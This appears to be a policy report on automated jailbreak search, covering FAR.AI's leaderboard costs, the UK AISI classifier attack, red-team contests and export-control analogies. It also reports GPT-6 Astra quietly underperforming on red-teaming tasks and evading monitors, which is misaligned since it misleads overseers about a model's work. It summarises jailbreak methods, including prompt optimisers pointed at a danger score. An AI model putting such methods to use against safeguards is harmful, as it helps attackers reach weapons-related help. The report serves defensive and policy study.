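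Attackers often have good alternatives to models like Claude. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. FAR.AI researchers later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for another study and to produce sample answers. An attacker gains nothing by searching for a Claude jailbreak if DeepSeek-V4-Pro can answer the question well.

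The advantage an attacker gains from jailbreaking a stronger model will vary over time. F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), a security vendor's newsletter, reports that the capability gap between open and closed models is narrowing, while the security gap has stayed about the same. If that continues, jailbreaking a well-defended model will mostly give an attacker capabilities months before open models have them.

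### FAR.AI's test of four models

The most detailed figures on cost come from a leaderboard that FAR.AI launched in July 2026. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), compared the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The team assembled its attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. There are more than 100 million permitted combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, explosives, cyber, and combined radiological and nuclear.

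Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in an area, the team tried it on 24 new ones there, and if it worked on half of those, on the full 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the full set, or 54 requests, in at least one area. The first stage alone required 1,500 × 40 × 4 = 240,000 prompts. The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the total at several hundred thousand.

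| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The same software ran both sets, so the improvement came from the expert's knowledge of which components tend to work. The expert hadn't tuned the attacks to any particular model or area, and Timm and colleagues think tuning them would have produced more universal jailbreaks.

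FAR.AI's toolkit also doesn't use a model's replies to improve the next attack, which section 1 treated as central to a search. It generates combinations, tests them and discards the failures. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adapt to the target, which they consider especially effective against the best-defended models but too expensive to run across so many attacks and requests.

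The team checked the software that judged the replies against human labels on 600 of them. The software counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%, just above the threshold. The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

This matters most for biology, where the team found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The judge missed a third of the real successes in that area, so with evenly spread misses even a perfect jailbreak would score 67% and fail. The bar was not impossible to clear, though, since ten expert-chosen attacks on the earlier Grok 4.3 had passed it in biology. Still, the biology result is weaker evidence of security than the zero suggests. (The launch announcement's claim that $58 bought an attack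 that worked in every area conflicts with the report on this point.)

### From search spending to the price of a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are averages: the money spent on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it produced. Working backwards gives the approximate spending:

- Grok 4.5: 63 × $58 ≈ $3,650
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 18 × $278 ≈ $5,000

An attacker can stop after finding one jailbreak. If 63 of 1,000 attacks work and the attacker tries them in random order, the first success takes an average of 1,001 ÷ 64, or about 16, attempts and costs about $57 at roughly $3.65 per attack. The same calculation for Gemini gives about 53 attempts and $264. The averages are therefore fair estimates of the cost of a first success, at least for someone who already has the toolkit.

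The attacker also has to know that the jailbreak is reliable, so Timm and colleagues made a second estimate that accounts for this. It assumes that the attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and then confirms those that pass on about 100. It also allows for near-duplicates, because ten variants of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Biology is again the exception. The announcement's most striking number, $24 for Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, appears to be a simple average, and the stricter estimate for the same area is $206.

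All these sums are small, but they leave out the work of building the toolkit. FAR.AI says they measure how hard an attack is to find with its own tools, not the attack's market price. They are more useful for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

### What a result of zero means

The $14,200 figure comes from a standard argument about experiments in which nothing happens. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all possible attacks would work. The chance that $n$ random attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

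$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 failures, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in the pool would work, so an attacker should expect to try at least about 330 before finding one that does. Timm and colleagues put this bound into their cost formula and get $14,200. The true cost could be much higher, or the pool may contain no working attack.

The lack of successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore good evidence that recombining known tricks with little effort no longer works on them. The expert's 500 attacks failed too. Overly strict judging software is unlikely to explain the result, because team members read 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models and found no real jailbreaks that it had missed.

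But the bound covers only attacks drawn from the same pool in the same way. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (June 2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three models checked each apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. FAR.AI's first leaderboard left out adaptive attacks, so its $14,200 figure can't be used to estimate what an adaptive search would cost.

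Results for one version of a model may also be a poor guide to the next. Grok 4.5 fixed the biology weakness found in Grok 4.3 but had at least as many universal jailbreaks in the other areas. F5's August test also ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. A later ranking, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has Grok 4.7 in third place, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. F5's attacks differ from FAR.AI's, so this doesn't prove that SpaceXAI fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found, but it is a reason not to quote $58 as the price of breaking Grok today.

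For models released in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% for Astra and 6.2% for Neon.

A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when software makes the attempts. If attempts were independent, 50 of them at a 1.4% success rate would have a $1 - 0.986^{50}$, or about 51%, chance of succeeding at least once. At a 5.7% success rate, the chance would be about 95%. Real attempts resemble one another, so these figures are probably too high, and one success is far from a universal jailbreak. Still, software can help an attacker simply by rewording a request more times than a person would have the patience to.

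### The attack on two leading classifiers

The UK AI Security Institute's black-box method of February 2026, mentioned in section 1, is the clearest case of automation doing what people had found very difficult. It targeted the classifiers protecting Anthropic's models and the one that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. From each query, the attacker learns only whether the classifier flagged it (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*).

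UK AISI's summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that the attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries and $330. The researchers scored answers to difficult biology questions by checking for specific technical details. The attack raised the average score from zero to 25.5%, and basic extra prompting raised it to 68%. The attack on OpenAI's classifier took about 800,000 queries and $210, and the average score was 75.6%. The researchers used only a few questions to search for the jailbreaks, but the jailbreaks also worked on other questions.

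Feedback made the difference here. The Institute reports that unguided random search failed completely, even against basic classifiers.

An attack that gets past a classifier could be of little use if it makes the model's answers much worse. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers they obtained were accurate. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much ability three Claude models lost under several jailbreaks. The Institute's method got 92 to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. It was the only method tested that had a high evasion rate and caused little loss of ability on all three models.

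The few hundred dollars covered only the queries, at about 2,000 per dollar in Anthropic's case. The Institute's researchers spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. That much of such a researcher's time costs far more than $330, and few criminals could do the work at all.

The researchers also had accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. At one query a second, 660,000 queries take more than a week, and the Institute expects that repeated flags would get an ordinary account closed before then. An attacker would have to spread the search over many accounts and replace any that the host closed, and the Institute did not estimate the cost. The researchers overcame the model's refusal training with a simple jailbreak that a person, rather than the automated method, had found.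 They say this step is much easier than defeating the classifiers.

So the tool mattered against the best-defended layer of the best-defended models, and for an attacker with expertise, patience and a supply of accounts. A well-funded state agency might fit that description. An easy-to-use version would save the next attacker the weeks of specialist work, but that attacker would still need the accounts. The Institute has published neither its code nor the attack text.

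### Evidence of criminal use

Timm and colleagues cite real cases of AI misuse, but these cases are not evidence that jailbreak-search tools contributed. They involve lone attackers who used models to plan shootings and bombings, a terrorist group that used them in combat and in its daily operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues don't say how these users got the help they wanted. Some may have asked questions that no safeguard blocked, and others may have used jailbreaks written by hand.

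Most criminals would probably not need such tools, because an attacker who can get a usable answer from a poorly defended model has no reason to run hundreds of thousands of queries against a well-defended one. The more likely users are groups that need the best available model for long, technical projects, such as breaking into a well-protected network.

Such users would be hard to count from outside. A search against a hosted model leaves the hosting company with a record of flagged queries, but the company may not be able to tell whether a program or a persistent person sent them, and it doesn't have to publish what it finds. If the attacker develops the jailbreak on a downloaded model and then tries it once on a hosted one, the company sees only the final prompt.

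### Human red-teamers and automated search

Automated search can help defenders find weaknesses that people would find only at high cost. According to UK AISI, human red-teamers had spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's classifiers, nearly two years of full-time work for one person, and found only one fully successful attack. AISI's program then produced another for $330 in queries. Anthropic confirmed that the automated attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

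The comparison favors the program, because the 3,700 hours include every failed approach, while the $330 excludes the months spent developing it. But people have to put in new hours for each new model, while the program can run again, so its cost per test falls with every model and classifier version it attacks.

Public contests give a different picture of human effort. In Gray Swan's contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke the models 157,308 times, or about once every 36 messages. Only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the hardest model and 11.4% against the easiest. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes since its contests began in September 2024.

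These yields can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's, because a break in the contest is a single success, whereas FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on at least 54 different requests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also warns that contestants' skill varies enormously, and that many submissions come from beginners or from people resubmitting the same thing, perhaps with a script. It adds that automated methods make far more attempts, so a success rate per attempt makes them look worse even when they find more weaknesses in less time.

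Where researchers have compared automated tools and people on the same tasks, automation usually does better. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated approaches succeeded more often on most of the challenges it studied. They did best on challenges that rewarded systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better when creativity was needed. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites a finding that the most capable AI attackers perform about as well as experienced human red-teamers. It also notes that white-box programs find strange but effective inputs that people often miss. All this work is from 2025, and attacking models have become much stronger since then.

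A defender will get more from combining human testers with automated tools than from using either alone. FAR.AI's best results came from a person choosing the attacks and a program running them.

### What defenders do with the results

Developers want to find weaknesses before they release a model. The Institute's red team has spent two years attacking models for the leading companies and has broken every one it has tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies gives the same 100% success rate but says that attacks have become significantly harder as the companies have improved their safeguards. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI's testing of GPT-5 with OpenAI, along with another of its tests, led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. Such testing mixes manual and automated attacks, so these results can't be attributed to automation alone.

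Developers can also use successful attacks as training data, as OpenAI does with those from GPT-Red. Timm and colleagues say their method could produce millions of prompts for developing safeguards. They recommend that developers turn each jailbreak they discover into a reusable template, so that they can train the defence on the general trick and not just one wording of it.

Developers have to retest each new version of a model, and an automated test suite lets them rerun every known attack before each release. DeepSeek evidently didn't retest, or didn't act on the results, since an old public jailbreak worked unchanged on its new model. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a vendor's study of model safety, suggests holding back a deployment if the model has become more vulnerable to the most effective attacks.

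Independent comparison is the newest of these uses. Developers have mostly described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a model with its predecessor. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Several organisations are now trying to supply one:

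- MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that tests a system first under normal conditions and then under attack, using the same criteria both times.
- Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces an index that includes a test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. It also gives models credit for answering harmless requests, so refusing everything is not a way to win.

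Comparing how well models resist jailbreaks requires attacking them, and the results can be quite specific. FAR.AI sent each model its harmful test requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the host blocked before the model answered. Google's system blocked nearly all the biology requests but none of those about explosives, cyberattacks, or radiological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro in those three areas but found none in biology. Google or its customers could use these results to judge where another layer of protection would help most.

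Even random attacks helped locate weak spots. Across the ten combinations of area and model for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both methods ranked the weak spots in nearly the same order. The expert's attacks succeeded much more often, but a developer without an expert could still use random attacks to learn what to fix first.

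General-purpose models may not be a safe substitute for dedicated tools. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. A team that relied on such a model to write its attacks could mistake weak attacks for strong safeguards. Timm and colleagues also had to use open-weight models to rate their test requests, because the safeguards on proprietary models often made them refuse.

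### Who loses if the tools become scarce

OpenAI would lose little if public jailbreak-search tools disappeared, because it has GPT-Red and the computing power to train a successor. Anthropic and Google could build what they needed. The Institute develops its own methods and has arrangements with the companies.

A small developer is in a worse position. Many small companies could afford to repeat FAR.AI's random search, which would cost a few thousand dollars per model in queries. Building the toolkit is harder, and FAR.AI lists eleven technical contributors to the project. With shared software such as PyRIT or garak, a company with one security engineer can do a reasonable part of this work. Without such software, the company would probably do no systematic testing or pay someone else to do it.

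If these tools were restricted, university researchers would lose a subject of study and the means to check developers' claims. This would add to the obstacles they already face. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that existing safe-harbour promises may not clearly apply. Researchers also have to deal with inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that can stop them from publishing.

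Companies that deploy other firms' models are probably the largest group of defenders. A bank that connects a chatbot to its customer records adds instructions, data and software that the model's developer never saw, so the developer's test results don't cover that combination. SecurityBrief UK, reporting on F5's rankings, says businesses typically need independent checks against their own threats and ways of using a model. Hosted testing services could meet some of this demand if the customer can afford them and will let an outsider probe the system.

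If these tools became scarce, an attacker could switch to a weaker model, while the bank would still have to secure the one it uses. This is the best argument against restricting the ordinary tools, but it holds only if weaker models remain good enough for most attackers.

### When wider availability favours defence

Defenders benefit from a shared tool if they can fix the weaknesses it finds before attackers exploit them. They have a good chance of doing so for the weaknesses in FAR.AI's test, because all of them involved known classes of attack, and other developers already had defences running against each class. The repairs will take time, since the strongest safeguards in the test had taken more than a year of work, but they don't require a scientific breakthrough.

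Companies may not use these tools even when they have them. Google could have spent $5,000 on a search like FAR.AI's before releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a shortage of software is not a plausible reason for the gaps. Public rankings may give companies a commercial reason to test their models and fix the flaws. FAR.AI also hopes that governments will make its minimum standard a condition of public contracts.

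Developers of hosted models have a considerable advantage over attackers. A developer can search for jailbreaks before release, with access to the classifier's internal scores and no risk of being banned, while an attacker has to search after release through accounts the host can monitor. The Institute's attack was much easier to run than a criminal's would be because the Institute was exempt from bans, and a developer can exempt its own testers too. The same program is therefore more useful to the defender, as long as the host watches for long runs of flagged queries. The Institute recommends this monitoring because its attack is a general method, and attackers may be able to get past a better classifier by running the search again.

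Defenders lose this advantage with open-weight models, because an attacker can search a downloaded copy in private and the developer can't repair that copy. Wider availability of the tools can still help someone decide whether to deploy such a model. It can also help a developer decide whether to release one, but only before the parameters are public.

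## How far does the comparison with intrusion software hold?

The closest parallel is that the 2013 controls applied to systems that generate intrusion software, and a jailbreak-search tool generates jailbreaks. The 2015 US draft in the Federal Register covered penetration-testing products, and an AI version interpreted the same way would cover products such as PyRIT.

Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the 2013 text, compared it with AI export controls in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published in June 2026. She was objecting to controls on a model, so her argument doesn't settle what to do about tools for attacking one. Extending the comparison to search tools takes further analysis, and the easiest way to begin is to rewrite the old definition to cover them and test it.

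### The 2013 definition, rewritten for AI

In an AI version, safety classifiers and account monitoring would replace the "monitoring tools" of the original, and refusal training would replace the "protective countermeasures". With the 2017 amendments included, an illustrative text might run as follows:

- A jailbreak is a prompt that someone has specially designed or modified to escape a model's classifiers or monitoring, or to defeat its refusal training, and that draws out help the developer has set the model to refuse.
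- The control covers software specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver jailbreaks.
- It also covers unpublished know-how for developing jailbreaks, except where someone shares it with the people responsible for a repair in order to get the repair made.
- It does not cover jailbreaks themselves, or anything in the public domain.

One part of the 2013 text has no good equivalent for language models. It refers to changing a program's "standard execution path" so that the program carries out instructions from outside. An ordinary program has such a path because programmers specified what it should do and in what order. A language model normally carries out instructions from outside, so the phrase, applied literally, would cover every prompt.

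The rewritten text has to rely instead on what the developer forbids, which differs between companies and changes whenever a company adjusts a classifier. A prompt that counts as a jailbreak one week could be an ordinary request the next, and the legal status of the software that produced it might change too.

### Six items

Whether something should be controlled is a separate question from whether the definition covers it. A reasonable test is whether control would deprive attackers of something they could not easily replace, without hindering defenders more than attackers.

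| Item | Does the definition cover it? | Should a control cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| An academic optimiser's code | Yes, unless published | Rarely |
| An open-source testing framework | Its attack modules, unless published | No |
| A general prompt optimiser | No, but perhaps a modified copy | No |
| A chat model asked for variations of a prompt | No | No |
| A list of found jailbreaks | No | Only new and serious ones |
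| A safety-research prompt that works as a jailbreak | No | No, but the developer should hear of it |

Academic code fits the description most plainly. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) presents an optimiser called MemoAttack and describes its subject as automated jailbreak generation. The paper limits its intended use to authorised red-teaming, but neither the original definition nor the rewritten one makes an exception for that. Under the public-domain exemption, a group that shares its code only with chosen colleagues abroad may need a licence, even though a less cautious group that posts its code for anyone to download does not.

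Most of this code isn't worth controlling, because a competent reader can rebuild it from the paper. The UK AI Security Institute's unpublished program, which got past two leading companies' classifiers, is a better candidate for control. The definition treats both alike because it has no performance threshold. Export-control lists identify items that meet technical specifications, according to SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm. A specification for jailbreak tools would have to list the models a tool can defeat, and it would go out of date whenever a developer improved a classifier.

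Testing frameworks are harder to classify because people assemble them from interchangeable parts. *AJAR* (2026), a paper on adaptive red-teaming, discusses PyRIT along with HarmBench, a benchmark suite, and Inspect AI, which provides general tools for testing AI agents. PyRIT's attack modules would fit the definition, but Inspect AI would not, even though a tester could plug an attack module into it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found a similar mix among AI agents for security work, where 60 of the 113 systems it classified were directly offensive or broadly dual-use.

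The standard versions of these frameworks would be exempt because they are published, but a bank that wrote private attack modules to test its own chatbot and sent them to a foreign subsidiary would not be. Companies with commercial penetration-testing software faced the same difficulty under the 2015 US draft rule. Controlling these frameworks would hurt small developers and companies that deploy other firms' models most.

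Prompt optimisers exist for reasons unrelated to jailbreaking. DSPy, an open-source framework for building applications on language models, includes programs that try out different instructions for a model, score the answers and keep what works. A company might use one to make its customer-service bot more accurate. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, used the same programs for a different goal, which they write as

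$$s^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J(x, M(s,x))\big].$$

Here $s$ is the standing instruction given to the model $M$, $x$ is a user's question, and $J$ scores the answer. The search looks for the instruction with the highest average score. If $J$ measures accuracy, this is routine engineering. Shamsi and colleagues used a $J$ that measures danger, as judged by another model, and the average danger score rose for all four models they tested. The same software could be used to make a model safer by searching for the lowest danger score.

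The definition does not cover DSPy, which its makers designed to improve performance on ordinary tasks. The words "or modified" might cover a copy that someone has set up to maximise danger. The only controlled part would then be the scoring rule, which defenders also need to measure whether their models are safe. A control on DSPy itself would burden developers who have no interest in jailbreaks. Shamsi and colleagues call for access controls and monitoring when people use these capabilities in practice. The company hosting the target model is better placed to provide both than the publisher of a free library.

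Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) made a similar complaint about the 2013 text in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*. They argued that its definition of intrusion software confused a technique with one of its possible uses. Their example was Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts other programs and changes how they run. They thought it fitted the definition squarely, yet developers relied on it to patch, monitor and debug their products.

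An ordinary chat model is also outside the definition, even when a user asks it to reword a prompt that another model has refused. If the user connects it to a target and a scorer, however, the result is a jailbreak-search tool. The only specially designed part may be a short script joining the models. Such a script can affect whether a model complies. *A Survey on Agentic Security* cites a study in which models often refused offensive security tasks when asked directly but completed them as part of an agent framework. Still, many programmers could write such a script, and controlling the chat model would affect all its other users.

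The definition omits lists of found jailbreaks, the item an attacker could use with the least effort. This follows the original agreement, which did not cover intrusion software itself, as Just Security explained. The omission made sense for spyware that needed a vendor's console, but a user can paste a jailbreak directly into a chat window.

Most such lists are still poor targets for control, because old jailbreaks often stop working and developers and testers use them. The case for restriction considered here is strongest for a new universal jailbreak for a very capable model, but whoever holds one can restrict access to it without a licensing law. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, withheld the benchmark's attack prompts and code from the public but kept them available to authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

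Sometimes a jailbreak starts as a prompt written for another purpose. In 2025 a researcher wrote a prompt to produce data for a safety monitor, then found that a few hours of changes turned it into a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models. The definition would not cover the original prompt, because the researcher did not design it to get past a safeguard. It might cover an unpublished explanation of why the altered prompt works, unless the researcher was sending it to a developer so the problem could be fixed. Licensing doesn't work well for accidental discoveries like this, because researchers can't apply for a licence to cover a property they haven't noticed. They need somewhere to report the problem and some assurance that the developer won't close their account in response.

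### Defining by harm or by use

The rewritten definition works best on tools whose makers openly state their purpose, and these tend to be tools for defenders. Bratus and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by basing the control on the harm. Surveillance requires someone to receive data from the victim's machine, so they proposed controlling "exfiltration software", which sends data out without informed permission from the user, the administrator or the data's creator.

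The AI equivalent might be software designed to obtain help with listed harms, such as making biological weapons, without the model developer's permission. This definition would exclude DSPy and a bank's tests for leaks of customer records. But it would include independent tests like FAR.AI's if the developer had not agreed to them, so developers could choose who checks their safety claims. For open-weight models, it is not obvious whose permission should count.

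Jailbreak-search tools could also be controlled by end use or end user. SIPRI notes that export controls can apply on this basis even to unlisted items. A supplier could then sell a prompt optimiser to anyone except a customer it knew to be planning an attack. This approach suits private sales, where the seller can ask questions, but does not help with free downloads, where the publisher never deals with the user.

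### Where jailbreaks and intrusions differ

An attack on a router normally doesn't pass through the manufacturer's computers, so the manufacturer may never learn of it, but an attack on a hosted model passes through the developer's servers. This counts against controlling jailbreak-search tools, because the developer can act on misuse without knowing who has a copy of the tool. However, the developer sees little of an attacker who searches for jailbreaks on a downloaded model.

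Repairing a safeguard also differs from repairing software. A software vendor can usually fix a flaw by changing the faulty code, and the program otherwise works as before. To repair a safeguard, a developer typically retrains or adjusts a classifier that has learned from examples to separate acceptable requests from harmful ones. CNAS argues that this separation is always approximate, so some jailbreaks will remain possible. Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

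Moussouris argued in June that removing the reported behaviour would make the model worse at fixing bugs. In July, she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the repair had done so, because Fable 5 now passed some defensive work to a weaker model. But over-blocking need not be permanent. Anthropic has since narrowed Fable 5's biology classifiers, which had blocked even almost certainly harmless requests. A repair to a hosted model also reaches every user at once, whereas people may take months to install a software patch.

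A repair can look better in tests than it is. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same harmful requests stated plainly. The researchers suggest that some models may be refusing because a prompt looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a model would also refuse a harmless request that looked like one.

Because jailbreaks are hard to fix, a published one may stay useful for longer, which is a good reason to keep particular jailbreaks private. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon. For search tools, though, the same difficulty is mostly a reason against restriction, because a developer with a partial fix has to keep attacking it to find out what still gets through.

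Developers cannot repair copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded, and Maple and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution in publishing attacks. Old phones and routers that no longer receive updates have a similar problem, so open-weight models differ from ordinary software only in degree. Because jailbreaks will keep working on existing copies, there is some reason to restrict search tools aimed at open models. It is a weak reason, since several of these models are already easy to jailbreak and anyone who has the weights can also alter the model directly. The developer's decision to release the weights matters more than who has the search tool.

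Breaking into someone's computer is itself a harm, whereas a jailbroken answer harms no one until somebody acts on it. The answer's value to an attacker also depends on what was already available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to identify the flaw before any other tool could would have been severe. The same finding today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. This counts against broad control of jailbreak-search tools, since many of the jailbreaks they find give an attacker nothing new.

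Jailbreaking also differs from intrusion in who bears the risk, and this difference supports control. An owner who agrees to a penetration test bears much of the risk. A model's developer can agree to an attack on the model, but if someone uses the answers to make a weapon, the victims will not have agreed to the attack. Authorisation by the system's owner, which is central to the American rule of 2021, would therefore be a less complete safeguard for jailbreak-search tools.

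The comparison also depends on the type of harm. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points to a large economic gap between creating biological weapons and using AI agents to break into computers. Someone with a jailbroken answer about a pathogen still needs materials and laboratory work, whereas a jailbroken agent may be able to carry out part of a cyberattack itself.

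A flaw in a common software component can affect thousands of vendors, but only a handful of companies run the most capable hosted models. A researcher can therefore tell everyone able to fix a jailbreak without publishing it. This favours private disclosure, but has little bearing on who should have search tools. The researcher may not know which other models the jailbreak works on, so CNAS proposes that US agencies collect reports centrally, reproduce each attack and test it on models across the industry. Companies that deploy the models can't fix the flaw, but they also have an interest in knowing they are exposed.

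Finally, capable models can write the tools. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. This weakens any control on code, because a customer who could not get a licence might have a model write a substitute. Existing tools still matter, because the agents started with a library of earlier attacks, their results and a program for scoring new ones. A company that hosts such agents can also refuse to let them do this work.

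This difference from the intrusion software of 2013 has largely disappeared. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Controls on attack code have therefore become harder to justify in both fields.

### Two lessons from the precedent

Supporters of control can argue that the 2013 agreement had the right target but the American draft of 2015 implemented it badly. Access Now, a digital-rights group, concluded in 2015 that the controls were narrowly tailored to technologies whose only purpose was surveillance. An AI control on this model would cover finished attack systems that a company sells privately, with continuing support, to customers who want to misuse other companies' models. It would exempt papers, free frameworks and reports to developers. The later rules show that governments can write such exemptions.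 Licensing also gave the Italian and German authorities some power over Hacking Team and FinFisher.

This argument is weak because it assumes a similar market for jailbreak tools. Hacking Team sold to governments that depended on its updates, so the authorities had a supplier to regulate. Gray Swan and Promptfoo offer their tools for testing AI systems, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house. With no obvious equivalent of a spyware vendor to regulate, officials might apply a new control to the testing companies, much as the 2015 draft covered penetration-testing products. The argument would be much stronger if a company began selling and supporting jailbreak tools for customers who had no permission to attack their targets.

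Opponents cite the 2013 text as a warning. A 2026 commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus cites the text's vague definitions to argue against AI export controls. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* reports criticism that the Wassenaar controls and the EU's 2021 regulation hinder routine work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. Moussouris says in her July article that over-controlling dual-use technology "only weakens your own side" (Luta Security).

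This argument is stronger for jailbreak-search tools, because much of the searching is ordinary optimisation with a different score, and an attacker without a tool can often use a weaker model instead.

This is a convincing argument against defining a control by technique. It is less convincing for things that are scarce and hard to rebuild, such as GPT-Red or an unpublished universal jailbreak for a leading model. Most defenders have never had either, so keeping them restricted takes away nothing they now rely on. Moussouris was objecting to a much greater loss, that of a model defenders used in their daily work. Those who hold a trained attacker or an unpublished jailbreak can restrict access to it without anyone having to define a jailbreak-search tool.

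## What happened when the United States controlled a model because of a jailbreak?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a way past its safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The published accounts don't mention a jailbreak-search tool. Officials responded to the jailbreak by restricting the model that was attacked, whereas the 2013 controls and the 2015 draft targeted the tools used in attacks.

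### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were bad before Fable 5 came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier fight over a Pentagon contract. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court.

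Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, also caused friction. In April Anthropic gave it to 12 American firms to find and repair flaws in their own software, and later to about 40 more. The administration approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

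Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

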